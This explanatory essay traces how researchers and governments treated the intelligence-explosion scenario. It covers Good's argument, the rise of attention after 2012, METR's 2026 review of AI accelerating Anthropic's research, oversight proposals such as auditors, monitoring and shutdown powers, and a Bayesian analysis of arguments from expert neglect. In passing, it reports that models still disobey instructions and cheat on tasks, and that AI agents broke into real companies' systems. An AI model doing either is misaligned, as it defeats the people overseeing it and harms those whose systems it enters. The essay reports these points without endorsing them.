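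Governments also gave little thought to the wider consequences of any kind of AI, which may explain much of the remaining inattention to an intelligence explosion. The Commons committee began its inquiry because the British government, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The American subcommittee on AI was only five months old when the White House published its report. If officials had not yet worked out what they thought about existing AI, their silence about superintelligence does not need a separate explanation.

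The evidence in this section comes from open documents. The White House report describes how the government managed its "unclassified" AI research, which cost about $1.1 billion in 2015, and the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence all had seats on the subcommittee. Secret studies of the scenario may exist, since governments have hidden important work on computers before. Britain kept the code-breaking computers of Bletchley Park officially secret for about thirty years. A paper by a few intelligence analysts would be much easier to hide than a project to build a self-improving machine, which would have needed scarce hardware and some of the few people who knew how to do AI research. Open sources are therefore better evidence that no government made a large attempt to build such a machine than that no government ever studied the idea.

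## What brought the scenario to wider attention after 2012?

Selman, who co-chaired the AAAI panel, later described a change of mood among AI researchers. His account appears in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies. He recalled that the panel had wanted careful study but felt no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI, and members found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years after the panel, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, and progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

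Selman's main reason was that machines were starting to see and hear. Researchers had developed many of AI's methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that the system would be given a description of its surroundings, and for fifty years nothing could provide one well. Selman's example was Stanley, the driverless car that Sebastian Thrun's team at Stanford built in 2005, which drove around "blind". The best-known breakthrough came in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry. Once programs could recognise objects, researchers could apply the older methods to what those programs recognised.

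Selman thought this success also supported Hans Moravec's view that hardware had been the main limit on AI. The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He admitted that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had already moved away from neural networks. He also mentioned unprecedented commercial interest from Google, Facebook and Baidu.

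Human-level AI now looked nearer, though none of this bears directly on Good's argument. A machine that can label a photograph is not much closer to designing a better machine, and Selman gave no new reason to think that improvements would compound. If a main reason for the earlier neglect was that human-level AI seemed far off, attention should have risen once progress sped up, even without a better argument, and Selman describes this happening. The AI Impacts surveys also fit this explanation, since researchers later moved their predicted dates for human-level AI earlier without changing their estimates of how likely an explosion was.

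Selman's is only one account, and he remembered the panel as milder than its report, which referred to "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". He also saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate dangers from their experiments, which physical containment reduced. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies behind them, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

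### A book, a meeting and a grant programme

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in July 2014 and became a bestseller. It was the first long treatment of the intelligence explosion from a major academic press, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers, warning that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet the people who had been issuing such warnings. Thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, then signed an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention an intelligence explosion, but a longer accompanying document on research priorities did, and quoted the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 panel.

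Bostrom's book probably didn't bring the scenario to wider attention by itself, because others had made much the same case years earlier. Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in 2008, and Chalmers's paper came out in 2010, but neither had a comparable effect on AI researchers. Bostrom's readers, however, had just watched neural networks succeed where older methods had failed. The book and this progress came too close together for anyone to separate their effects properly, but Selman's list of causes includes only developments in AI and the industry around it.

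Money probably changed what researchers worked on more than what they believed. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and in July 2015 it divided about $7 million among 37 projects chosen from nearly 300 applications. Andrew Ng had complained that he did not know how to work productively on the danger of AI turning evil, and the grants paid researchers to look for ways to do so. Selman's slides had already suggested some topics, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour, or a separate AI module that monitors a running system. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and several colleagues published a list of "concrete problems", including how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase that is in its way. They wrote that researchers could study such accidents without invoking superintelligence.

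So researchers joined in once they had problems on which they could measure progress, as one would expect if the lack of such problems had kept them away. But most of this new work was about how to control AI systems, and very little was about whether an intelligence explosion would happen or how fast it would be. The grants are weaker evidence about whether researchers had earlier kept quiet to protect their funding. The nearly 300 applications show that researchers were interested in 2015, but not that they had been hiding concerns in 2005.

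The institute held its next large meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years before. The meeting produced a list of 23 principles. One is that AI systems designed to improve themselves recursively, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity, must be subject to strict safety and control measures. More than a thousand AI researchers signed the list, and in 2018 the California legislature endorsed it in a resolution that had no legal force. Only two years earlier, the White House had advised that superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

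### Systems that write code

Selman had listed common sense among the things machines still lacked. He gave the example of a large ball that crashed right through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", where a machine would have to work out whether "it" meant the ball or the table. Language models later came to answer such questions routinely. ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Within weeks, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

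Hinton had just left Google, and said he left so that he could speak about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. He is a clear example of a researcher who felt freer to talk after leaving a job, and such examples are hard to find in the early period. He also said that he had only recently changed his mind about how soon machines would surpass people, so he had not kept this worry to himself for decades.

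Language models also combined many tasks that AI researchers had treated separately. Unlike a program that sorts bolts, a system that translates, passes examinations and writes software can work on the software that trains its successor. The Hungarian science site Qubit reported in *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) that AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic accepted in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Researchers at such a company could see from their own work that machines might help design machines, as Good's paper had suggested.

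*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a continuing disagreement between observers who expect fully automated AI research and a rapid acceleration and those who regard AI assistance as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The subject had nonetheless become respectable. Shane Legg, who had raised it at the end of his 2008 thesis, had by 2026 co-written the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* with thirteen others (discussed in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter fasterplease). Philosophers had also returned to the subject. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) covers consequences as far from computer science as the government of outer space.

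In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its own model, Claude, was doing. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3 | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a brief instruction, while a person supervises |
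| AL5 | Everything, from finding the problem to deploying the solution |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, so finding out whether AI was speeding up AI research required measuring the speed directly. If the 26% that Claude led had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

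### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reviewed the evidence in May 2026 and thought it was still too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and the company might have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train it. That month METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion.

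Anthropic had set a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, and it invited METR to check.

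METR published its answer on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Those scores include unreleased models, and an earlier estimate without the newest of them was 1.7. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which weakens the alternative Todd had raised. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with a lot of uncertainty.

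By those central figures, AI had raised the pace from 1 to about 1.8, slightly below Anthropic's threshold, though the range of uncertainty extends above it. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. Either way, Anthropic's August statement is no longer good evidence that AI had not doubled its progress.

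Employees believed the effect was much larger. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. Both numbers can still be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work twelve times as fast and the rest no faster, the whole would go twice as fast, and further gains on the same 55% would add little speed.

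METR gave several reasons for doubt. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work, and it was not confident about them. Outsiders can't easily judge any of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the deletions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's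 research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's scores seem to have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This doubling is not an intelligence explosion. The argument in the AI Impacts surveys was about progress more than ten times as fast, and Good's argument requires each improvement to help produce the next. A useful tool that everyone adopted in the same year could cause a single speedup like this one. A feedback loop should keep making progress faster, and one year of data is too little to show whether that will happen.

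Some well-informed people were still surprised. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. These forecasters were already among the most worried, so their surprise is some sign that the evidence was strong, although they all revised their views based on the same partly hidden report.

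### How strong is the loop?

Five weeks before METR's report, Chan and colleagues had published a paper that gave reasons to expect more acceleration. They reason that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems, while software can run in many copies at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better systems. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), they estimate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if nothing got in the way. They do not think the explosion has begun, but they suspect that the newest systems are close to the turning point.

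The paper also describes possible obstacles. Models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and training a large one takes three months or more. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) also lists hardware limits, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research. The authors think the loop could overcome these obstacles, but call their evidence preliminary.

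In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist Ramez Naam calculates from current data that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. That corresponds to a value between 0.1 and 0.2 for Yudkowsky's *k*, which means each improvement would set off a series of smaller ones that together add only 11 to 25% to the original gain. Cunningham and colleagues also judged in September 2026 that the feedback loops were too weak so far. Naam still expects AI to progress very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

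METR's finding doesn't refute him, because AI could double the pace of research once without accelerating it further. But it is evidence against his estimate, since METR saw no strong diminishing returns at the company it examined, whereas his figures come from public data.

Naam has also challenged the idea of millions of extra researchers. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he claims that many agents working in parallel solve more problems in a given time, but that their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. A million copies would be a huge help if AI research mainly needs many routine experiments, but most of them would add little if it depends on a few difficult ideas. Naam concedes that there are fewer experiments on this than he would like.

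Data on code are another possible clue. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24, and Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, asked what this implies about their total output. Suppose half of a researcher's time used to go to other work, AI cannot speed up that work, and code is useless without it. Then the researcher could produce at most twice as much useful code, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, or that much of the new code has little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his model.

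Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models fields where ideas need physical tests. An agent picks the best available idea with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random, and a share *r* of the ideas would work, so its next test succeeds with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. A perfect chooser (*β* = 1) can therefore never be more than ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1. In his simulations, the perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting but needed 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. The tenfold limit depends on the assumption that intelligence helps only in choosing among ideas, not in thinking of better ones or designing quicker tests. Luuk accepts that purely digital work avoids much of the delay. AI research is largely digital, so his argument gives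 more reason to expect a superintelligent machine to be slow in developing a new drug than in building its successor.

### What governments have agreed to

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked during the war. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention machines that design their successors.

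The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. By October the writers had to publish an early update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow. In those nine months the best AI score on a test of very hard questions from over 100 academic fields had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Governments now had a regular source of scientific advice on advanced AI, which they had lacked in the early period, but they were not obliged to act on it.

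Calls for action grew more specific in 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of real companies. In July, industry employees published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

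Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September and addressed it to policymakers. The 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel. Qubit notes that they speak for themselves, not their employers. AI researchers could no longer attribute the warnings to outsiders, as they could in 2009. The field was still not united. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that Yann LeCun, whom the press often groups with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part.

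The authors want auditors inside the leading companies, much as American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations. Companies would also have to report how much research AI is doing. The authors also propose a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, the means to shut down dangerous experiments in data centres, and emergency plans. They warn that if these rules were badly designed, a government could use them to slow every company except its favourite.

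The American government had adopted the language of superintelligence but did not share the worry about it. In a speech to the UN General Assembly that month, Trump rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, and asked American officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* reports him as saying that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Washington had responded to a rival's plans before, when it spent money on intelligent machines in the early 1980s because of Japan. This time the rivals also agreed to talk, and in late September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though Beijing's statement called it an AI dialogue.

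A few days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, as Chan and colleagues had asked for in part, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it. METR's investigation shows how much such an arrangement depends on the companies' consent. METR saw the data because Anthropic had invited it in, and Anthropic decided which of the roughly hundred pages anyone else could read. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, and that Anthropic was preparing to go public when the findings came out.

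## Was the lack of attention evidence against the scenario?

In June 2010 a LessWrong reader who used the name Yoreth asked why the mainstream hardly mentioned the singularity if it was going to matter so much. The question appeared in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010), a page for miscellaneous discussion, and Yoreth called the reasoning behind it "the majoritarian argument". It treats the behaviour of most experts and institutions as evidence about what is true. In steps, it runs:

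1. If the scenario is sound, an event of enormous importance is close, and a small group of programmers could bring it about.
2. If such an event were close, the mainstream would be discussing it and governments would be making massive efforts to create seed AI.
3. The mainstream hardly mentions it, and no government is making such an effort.
4. So the scenario is probably unsound.

Some of those who replied disputed the facts in step 3. *The New York Times* had published an article on the singularity that same week, and one reader thought Google searches for the word were rising. Another answered that "singularity" is also a common term in mathematics, and that too few people searched for "technological singularity" for Google to draw a graph. By then the AAAI panel had reported and the standard textbook had quoted Good, so "virtually no mention" was an exaggeration. But Yoreth was broadly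 right, especially about governments, as far as anyone knows.

Step 1 is more doubtful, because it adds to Good's argument the claims that the event is close and that a few programmers could cause it. Neglect may be evidence only against these two claims. Robin Hanson rejected the second claim but still expected growth to become extremely fast. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016), himself an advocate, ranked Hanson "among the most informed critics" of a "local" explosion, which starts with a single AI system and a small supporting team.

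Yoreth also found it odd that nobody was exaggerating the threat to get money out of governments. People can frighten officials with a false threat as easily as with a real one, so the absence of such attempts would be about equally surprising whether or not the threat was real, and it adds very little evidence against the scenario.

### The argument in numbers

The main inference, from neglect to unsoundness, is a matter of probability, and Bayes' rule gives its size. Let *S* be the hypothesis that the scenario is sound, and *N* the fact that researchers and governments neglected it. Then:

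P(*S* | *N*) = P(*S*) · P(*N* | *S*) / [P(*S*) · P(*N* | *S*) + P(not *S*) · P(*N* | not *S*)]

Suppose that before considering the neglect, someone gives the scenario a probability of 0.3 of being sound. Suppose also that institutions would have neglected an unsound scenario with probability 0.95 (not 1, because governments sometimes back unsound ideas) and a sound one with probability 0.8. After considering the neglect, the probability that the scenario is sound is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95), or about 0.27. If institutions would have neglected a sound scenario with a probability of only 0.3, the result is about 0.12.

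These numbers are only illustrations, but they show what the result depends on:

| Chance of neglect if the scenario is sound | Probability after neglect | Probability if there had been attention instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The majoritarian argument deserves some weight, as the right-hand column shows, although one reply in the thread called it a distraction that people should forget altogether. A month before the thread, *But Somebody Would Have Noticed* (Alicorn, 2010) had questioned the habit of dismissing a claim because others would surely have spotted it. One reader of that post defended the habit by citing conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if hearing from credible witnesses would raise your estimate, not hearing from them must lower it. Anyone who would have thought the scenario more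 likely if a government had run a seed-AI project in 1985 must therefore think it at least slightly less likely because none did. By the same rule, someone who counted the lack of attention in 2010 against the scenario should count some of the attention since 2012 in its favour.

The effects can differ greatly in size, however. In the second row, attention would have more than doubled the probability, while neglect lowers it by about three percentage points. Neglect was expected whether or not the scenario was sound, so it is only weak evidence.

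The neglect by researchers and the neglect by governments were not independent evidence against the scenario. Officials got their advice about AI largely from AI researchers, and some researchers took their colleagues' silence as a sign that someone had already dealt with the question. Treating the two as independent, each with the figures in the third row, would lower the probability to 0.04 instead of 0.12. Counting each of the fifty years of neglect as a separate judgment would be a mistake for the same reason.

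Both sides can accept the arithmetic. If they start with the same probability for the scenario, their disagreement is about institutions rather than machines, because it concerns how likely researchers and governments were to ignore the scenario if it was sound.

### Would governments have acted on a sound warning?

Alan Crowe, another participant in the thread, called Yoreth's argument "ahistorical". He wrote that the American government had put a lot of money into AI and been disillusioned, which was different from being unaware. Another reply was that AI researchers had raised false alarms thirty years earlier, so their predictions no longer carried much weight.

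If that is right, the neglect after about 1970 is poor evidence against the scenario, because officials who had been disappointed once would have ignored it even if it were sound. Hanson raises a related worry in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he suggests that early public alarm about a remote risk could make people less willing to believe in it once it becomes acute. But disappointment doesn't explain why hardly anyone studied the scenario in the 1960s, when confidence in AI was high. A defender of the majoritarian argument should therefore rely on the neglect in that decade.

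The most useful reply came from a commenter whose name no longer appears, who made two points, one about time and one about money. The first was that governments plan over short periods, and the chance of a great advance in basic AI research in any such period was small, even if it was substantial over the long run. If the chance is 2% a year, it is about 8% over a four-year term, which a minister can ignore with little risk of embarrassment, but about 64% over fifty years. Each government in those fifty years could make a defensible choice not to prepare, and together they would have failed to prepare for a likely event. The commenter compared this to Hurricane Katrina and to the oil spill then under way in the Gulf of Mexico, two disasters that were improbable in any one year.

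The commenter's point about money was that states very rarely launch crash programmes in basic science for a speculative use. According to the commenter, nuclear fission got one only after decades of experiments, a practical demonstration of a chain reaction and the threat of a Nazi bomb. The first two claims are wrong. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, and the US Army took over the American bomb project less than four years later, in the summer of 1942. That was some months before the Chicago reactor sustained the first chain reaction. The commenter is right about the threat of a Nazi bomb, and it is hard to imagine the Manhattan Project without it.

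The corrected dates weaken the commenter's case in one way, since a government did commit to building a bomb before anyone had shown that a self-sustaining chain reaction was possible. But by 1942 that government had much more than an argument. Physicists had measured the neutrons that fission releases, and in 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, though the true figure is more than ten times larger. Nobody could have given an official a comparable calculation for an intelligence explosion. Solomonoff's 1985 model comes closest, but its key quantities were guesses.

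### Nuclear weapons and the climate before anyone acted

Another commenter cited the history of nuclear weapons as evidence that people can be slow to take in a danger of this size. Soon after World War II, Bertrand Russell told the House of Lords that more and more nations would acquire the bomb until mutual annihilation was certain. According to the commenter, the Lords agreed but thought it was a problem for their grandchildren. The commenter also said that for decades after the idea of a nuclear bomb appeared, only physicists seriously discussed the possibility of nuclear war.

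The story about Russell doesn't help much, because by then two cities had been destroyed and the bomb was at the centre of world politics. The Lords were putting off a danger that nobody doubted. The years before the war are a better comparison. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, so the idea was never confined to physicists. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He patented the idea and offered it to the War Office, which saw no reason to keep it secret. The Admiralty agreed to keep it secret in 1936, but did not start a research programme.

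So for about twenty-five years after Wells, governments and most experts ignored a sound idea about an enormously powerful weapon, and for five years after Szilard they ignored a fairly exact version of it. They had some excuse, because Szilard did not know which element would sustain the reaction, and his first candidate, beryllium, does not. Attention came quickly once the discovery of fission supplied the missing step. Within a year, Franklin Roosevelt had set up a committee on uranium, though its first budget was only $6,000.

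This suggests that people are more likely to neglect a sound idea when they can observe little of its mechanism. The chance of neglect was high for a nuclear bomb in 1935 and low in 1941, though the idea was equally sound in both years. For nearly all of the period from 1950 to 2012, the intelligence explosion was in a similar position to the bomb in 1935, because no machine could do enough design work to be worth measuring. That is a reason to put the chance of neglect closer to 0.8 than to 0.3.

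The unnamed commenter also cited global warming. Scientists had seen it as theoretically inevitable since the Eisenhower administration, the commenter wrote, but politicians began to act only after a long period of actual warming. "Theoretically inevitable" is too strong for the 1950s, but the order of events is right. Regular measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide began in 1958, President Johnson's science advisers warned him about carbon dioxide in 1965, and governments did not sign a treaty until 1992.

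But climate change is a good precedent only for inaction by governments, which was half of what Yoreth found suspicious. Governments failed to act on climate change for decades, but scientists studied it throughout, and official advisers wrote about it within a few years of the first good measurements. The lack of research on the intelligence explosion therefore needs another explanation.

### Claims that experts were right to ignore

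The flaw in both precedents is that people remember them because the danger turned out to be real. Applying Bayes' rule also requires knowing how often experts and governments ignore false claims, and nobody keeps a record of such cases.

Experts are sometimes right to ignore a claim. In March 1951 the Argentine president, Juan Perón, announced that a physicist called Ronald Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion on an island in a Patagonian lake. Most physicists abroad didn't believe it, and few spent any time on it. An Argentine commission confirmed the following year that they were right. Perón's government had paid for a laboratory on the island, so official enthusiasm for an idea doesn't prove it is sound.

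Readers of Alicorn's post gave other examples. Amateurs still send mathematicians short proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s with very advanced methods. A mathematician can assume that a new short proof is wrong without reading it, because so many able people searched for one for so long. Another reader described a self-taught physicist who concluded that Einstein's equation should be *e* = *mc*. If he were right, physicists would routinely get wrong answers in their work.

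The same discussion included cases in which experts had missed something. Chemists worked on carbon for more than a century before they found C60, a stable molecule shaped like a football. Theorists had described it in 1966 and 1970. One reader's colleague had seen a huge peak in his data where C60 would be, but he was busy with his thesis and did not follow it up. In computer vision, a method called graph cuts was in print for about ten years before researchers went back to it and used it to solve several of the field's main problems.

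One of Alicorn's readers proposed that "somebody would have noticed" is good evidence against a claim when the claim is easy to test, its consequences would be hard to ignore, and the people who reject it regularly test it in their work. The mistaken version of Einstein's equation meets all three conditions. A short proof of Fermat's theorem comes close, since so many people were looking for one. The intelligence explosion met none of them before 2012. Good's claim was about machines more advanced than any that existed, so daily laboratory work could not provide evidence for or against it. A researcher who built a vision program in 1975 would have had the same results whether Good was right or wrong.

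Even if somebody had noticed, outsiders might not know. Alicorn gives the example of a niece in a religious community who is sure that if God didn't exist, somebody would have said so. Many people have said so, but she doesn't meet them. Something similar happened in AI, where Michie's 1972 poll found concern that had not appeared in the journals.

These considerations all weaken the inference from silence, but one observation in the LessWrong thread strengthens it. A reader called JoshuaZ pointed out that people who believe in a technology talk about it more than people who doubt it. Physicists who expect practical fusion power within fifty years press for funding, while those who don't generally work on something else. People sometimes fairly use this to discount what enthusiasts say about AI. But it also means that a field full of quiet doubters would look exactly like the AI field of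 1990, so some of that field's silence was probably disbelief. And if believers tend to speak up, the fact that few did so in AI's own journals suggests that there were few believers in the field.

### Silence and considered rejection

An expert who has studied and rejected an argument provides much better evidence against it than one who has never mentioned it. For example, in 1942 the Manhattan Project physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that it would not, and Teller later helped write a report explaining why. Their conclusion deserves confidence because they checked a definite mechanism against known physics.

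In the illustration, suppose that a group of competent people had examined Good's argument with the same care, and that they would have rejected it with probability 0.6 if it was unsound and 0.2 if it was sound. A rejection would then lower the probability that the argument was sound from 0.27 to 0.11, a much larger change than fifty years of silence produced.

No study of that kind existed in 2010. The nearest thing was the "overall skepticism" of the AAAI panel, which gave no reasons and did not clearly define what it doubted. Suppose such a panel was nearly as likely to be sceptical of a sound scenario as of an unsound one, say with probability 0.5 for a sound scenario and 0.7 for an unsound one. Its verdict would then lower the probability only from 0.27 to about 0.2. That is still a larger effect than the silence had in the same illustration, so Yoreth would have done better to cite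 the panel than to ask why nobody was talking.

Individual critics had gone further than the panel. In 2008, two years before Yoreth's question, Hanson and Yudkowsky held a book-length blog debate that gave readers a detailed case against a sudden takeover by one project. According to AI Impacts, Hanson has complained that people who worry about AI don't engage enough with their critics. Outsiders can mistake a careful rejection of the scenario for further neglect if few people answer it.

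Commenters in the thread also disputed whose rejection should count. Roko, a regular on the site, named seven well-known people who thought superhuman AI reasonably likely within 50 to 100 years, including Stephen Hawking, David Chalmers and Hanson, and said that nobody of similar standing had predicted the opposite. He was wrong, since Gordon Moore had doubted the singularity in *IEEE Spectrum* two years earlier, and another reader at once named Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter as people who thought machine intelligence was a long way off. JoshuaZ objected that none of the seven was an AI theorist. He also noticed that Roko had cited them for their views on when AI would arrive, while Yoreth's doubts applied to an intelligence explosion at any level of AI.

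Roko replied that AI had so little settled theory that a professor of the subject knew hardly anything useful that a physics graduate who could program did not. JoshuaZ partly conceded, but he and others made a good counterargument in passing, which was that AI researchers knew how many approaches had failed. That knowledge matters a great deal for predicting when human-level machines would arrive, but less for predicting what would happen afterwards. Whether improvements would compound is largely a question about returns to research, and economists who study growth had better tools for answering it. Before 2012, very few people knew both fields. The silence of AI researchers is therefore better evidence about when human-level machines would arrive than about what they would do next.

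Some prominent researchers knew about the scenario and stayed calm. Crowe named John McCarthy and Peter Norvig as mainstream figures who "know and are refraining from sounding the alarm". He meant to correct Yoreth's view that the mainstream was ignorant of the idea, but his point helps the majoritarian, since it suggests that informed researchers saw no cause for alarm. Their calm may have been mainly about timing, however. Someone who thinks, as McCarthy did, that AI could be centuries away can accept Good's whole argument and still see no reason to raise the alarm.

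Other critics rejected the scenario regardless of when it was supposed to happen. An economist at Econlib (2013), commenting on the publication of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate as a book, gave two reasons: clever adults don't get cleverer with time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. The first is true, but that is because people can't rewrite their own brains. The second is also true, but it matters where the process levels off. The chain reaction in an atomic bomb stops within about a millionth of a second, after it has released enough energy to destroy a city.

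The economist also wrote that when a prediction goes against everything he observes, his fallback is "I'll believe it when I see it". In Bayesian terms, this is a very low starting probability. If it is 0.01, neglect lowers it to about 0.008 on the second row's figures and to about 0.003 on the third row's, so one's view of institutions hardly affects the result. A reader who starts at 0.3 and a reader who starts at 0.01 would still disagree widely about how likely the scenario is, even if they agreed about why governments and researchers had neglected the scenario.

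## Should public money have paid for seed-AI research?

The majoritarian argument assumes that a government which believed in an intelligence explosion would try to build a seed AI. But such a government could have spent its money in at least three ways:

- paying engineers to build a seed AI
- paying researchers to find out whether an explosion could happen, how fast it would be and what might set it off
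- paying for work on keeping advanced AI safe, without trying to make it more capable

In 1962 Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built, and in 1970 he also asked for an association to deal with its dangers. People arguing about "funding the singularity" often treat these as one proposal. The two are compatible, but the first would have cost thousands of times as much as the second.

### Early estimates of the cost

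In a 1962 essay, Good estimated that the machine would cost 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). The central figure was a quarter of the cost of the Manhattan Project and is a little over $5 billion in 2026 prices. Good called this "cheap at the price". In 1959 he had suggested $100 million for the first machine good enough to design a better one.

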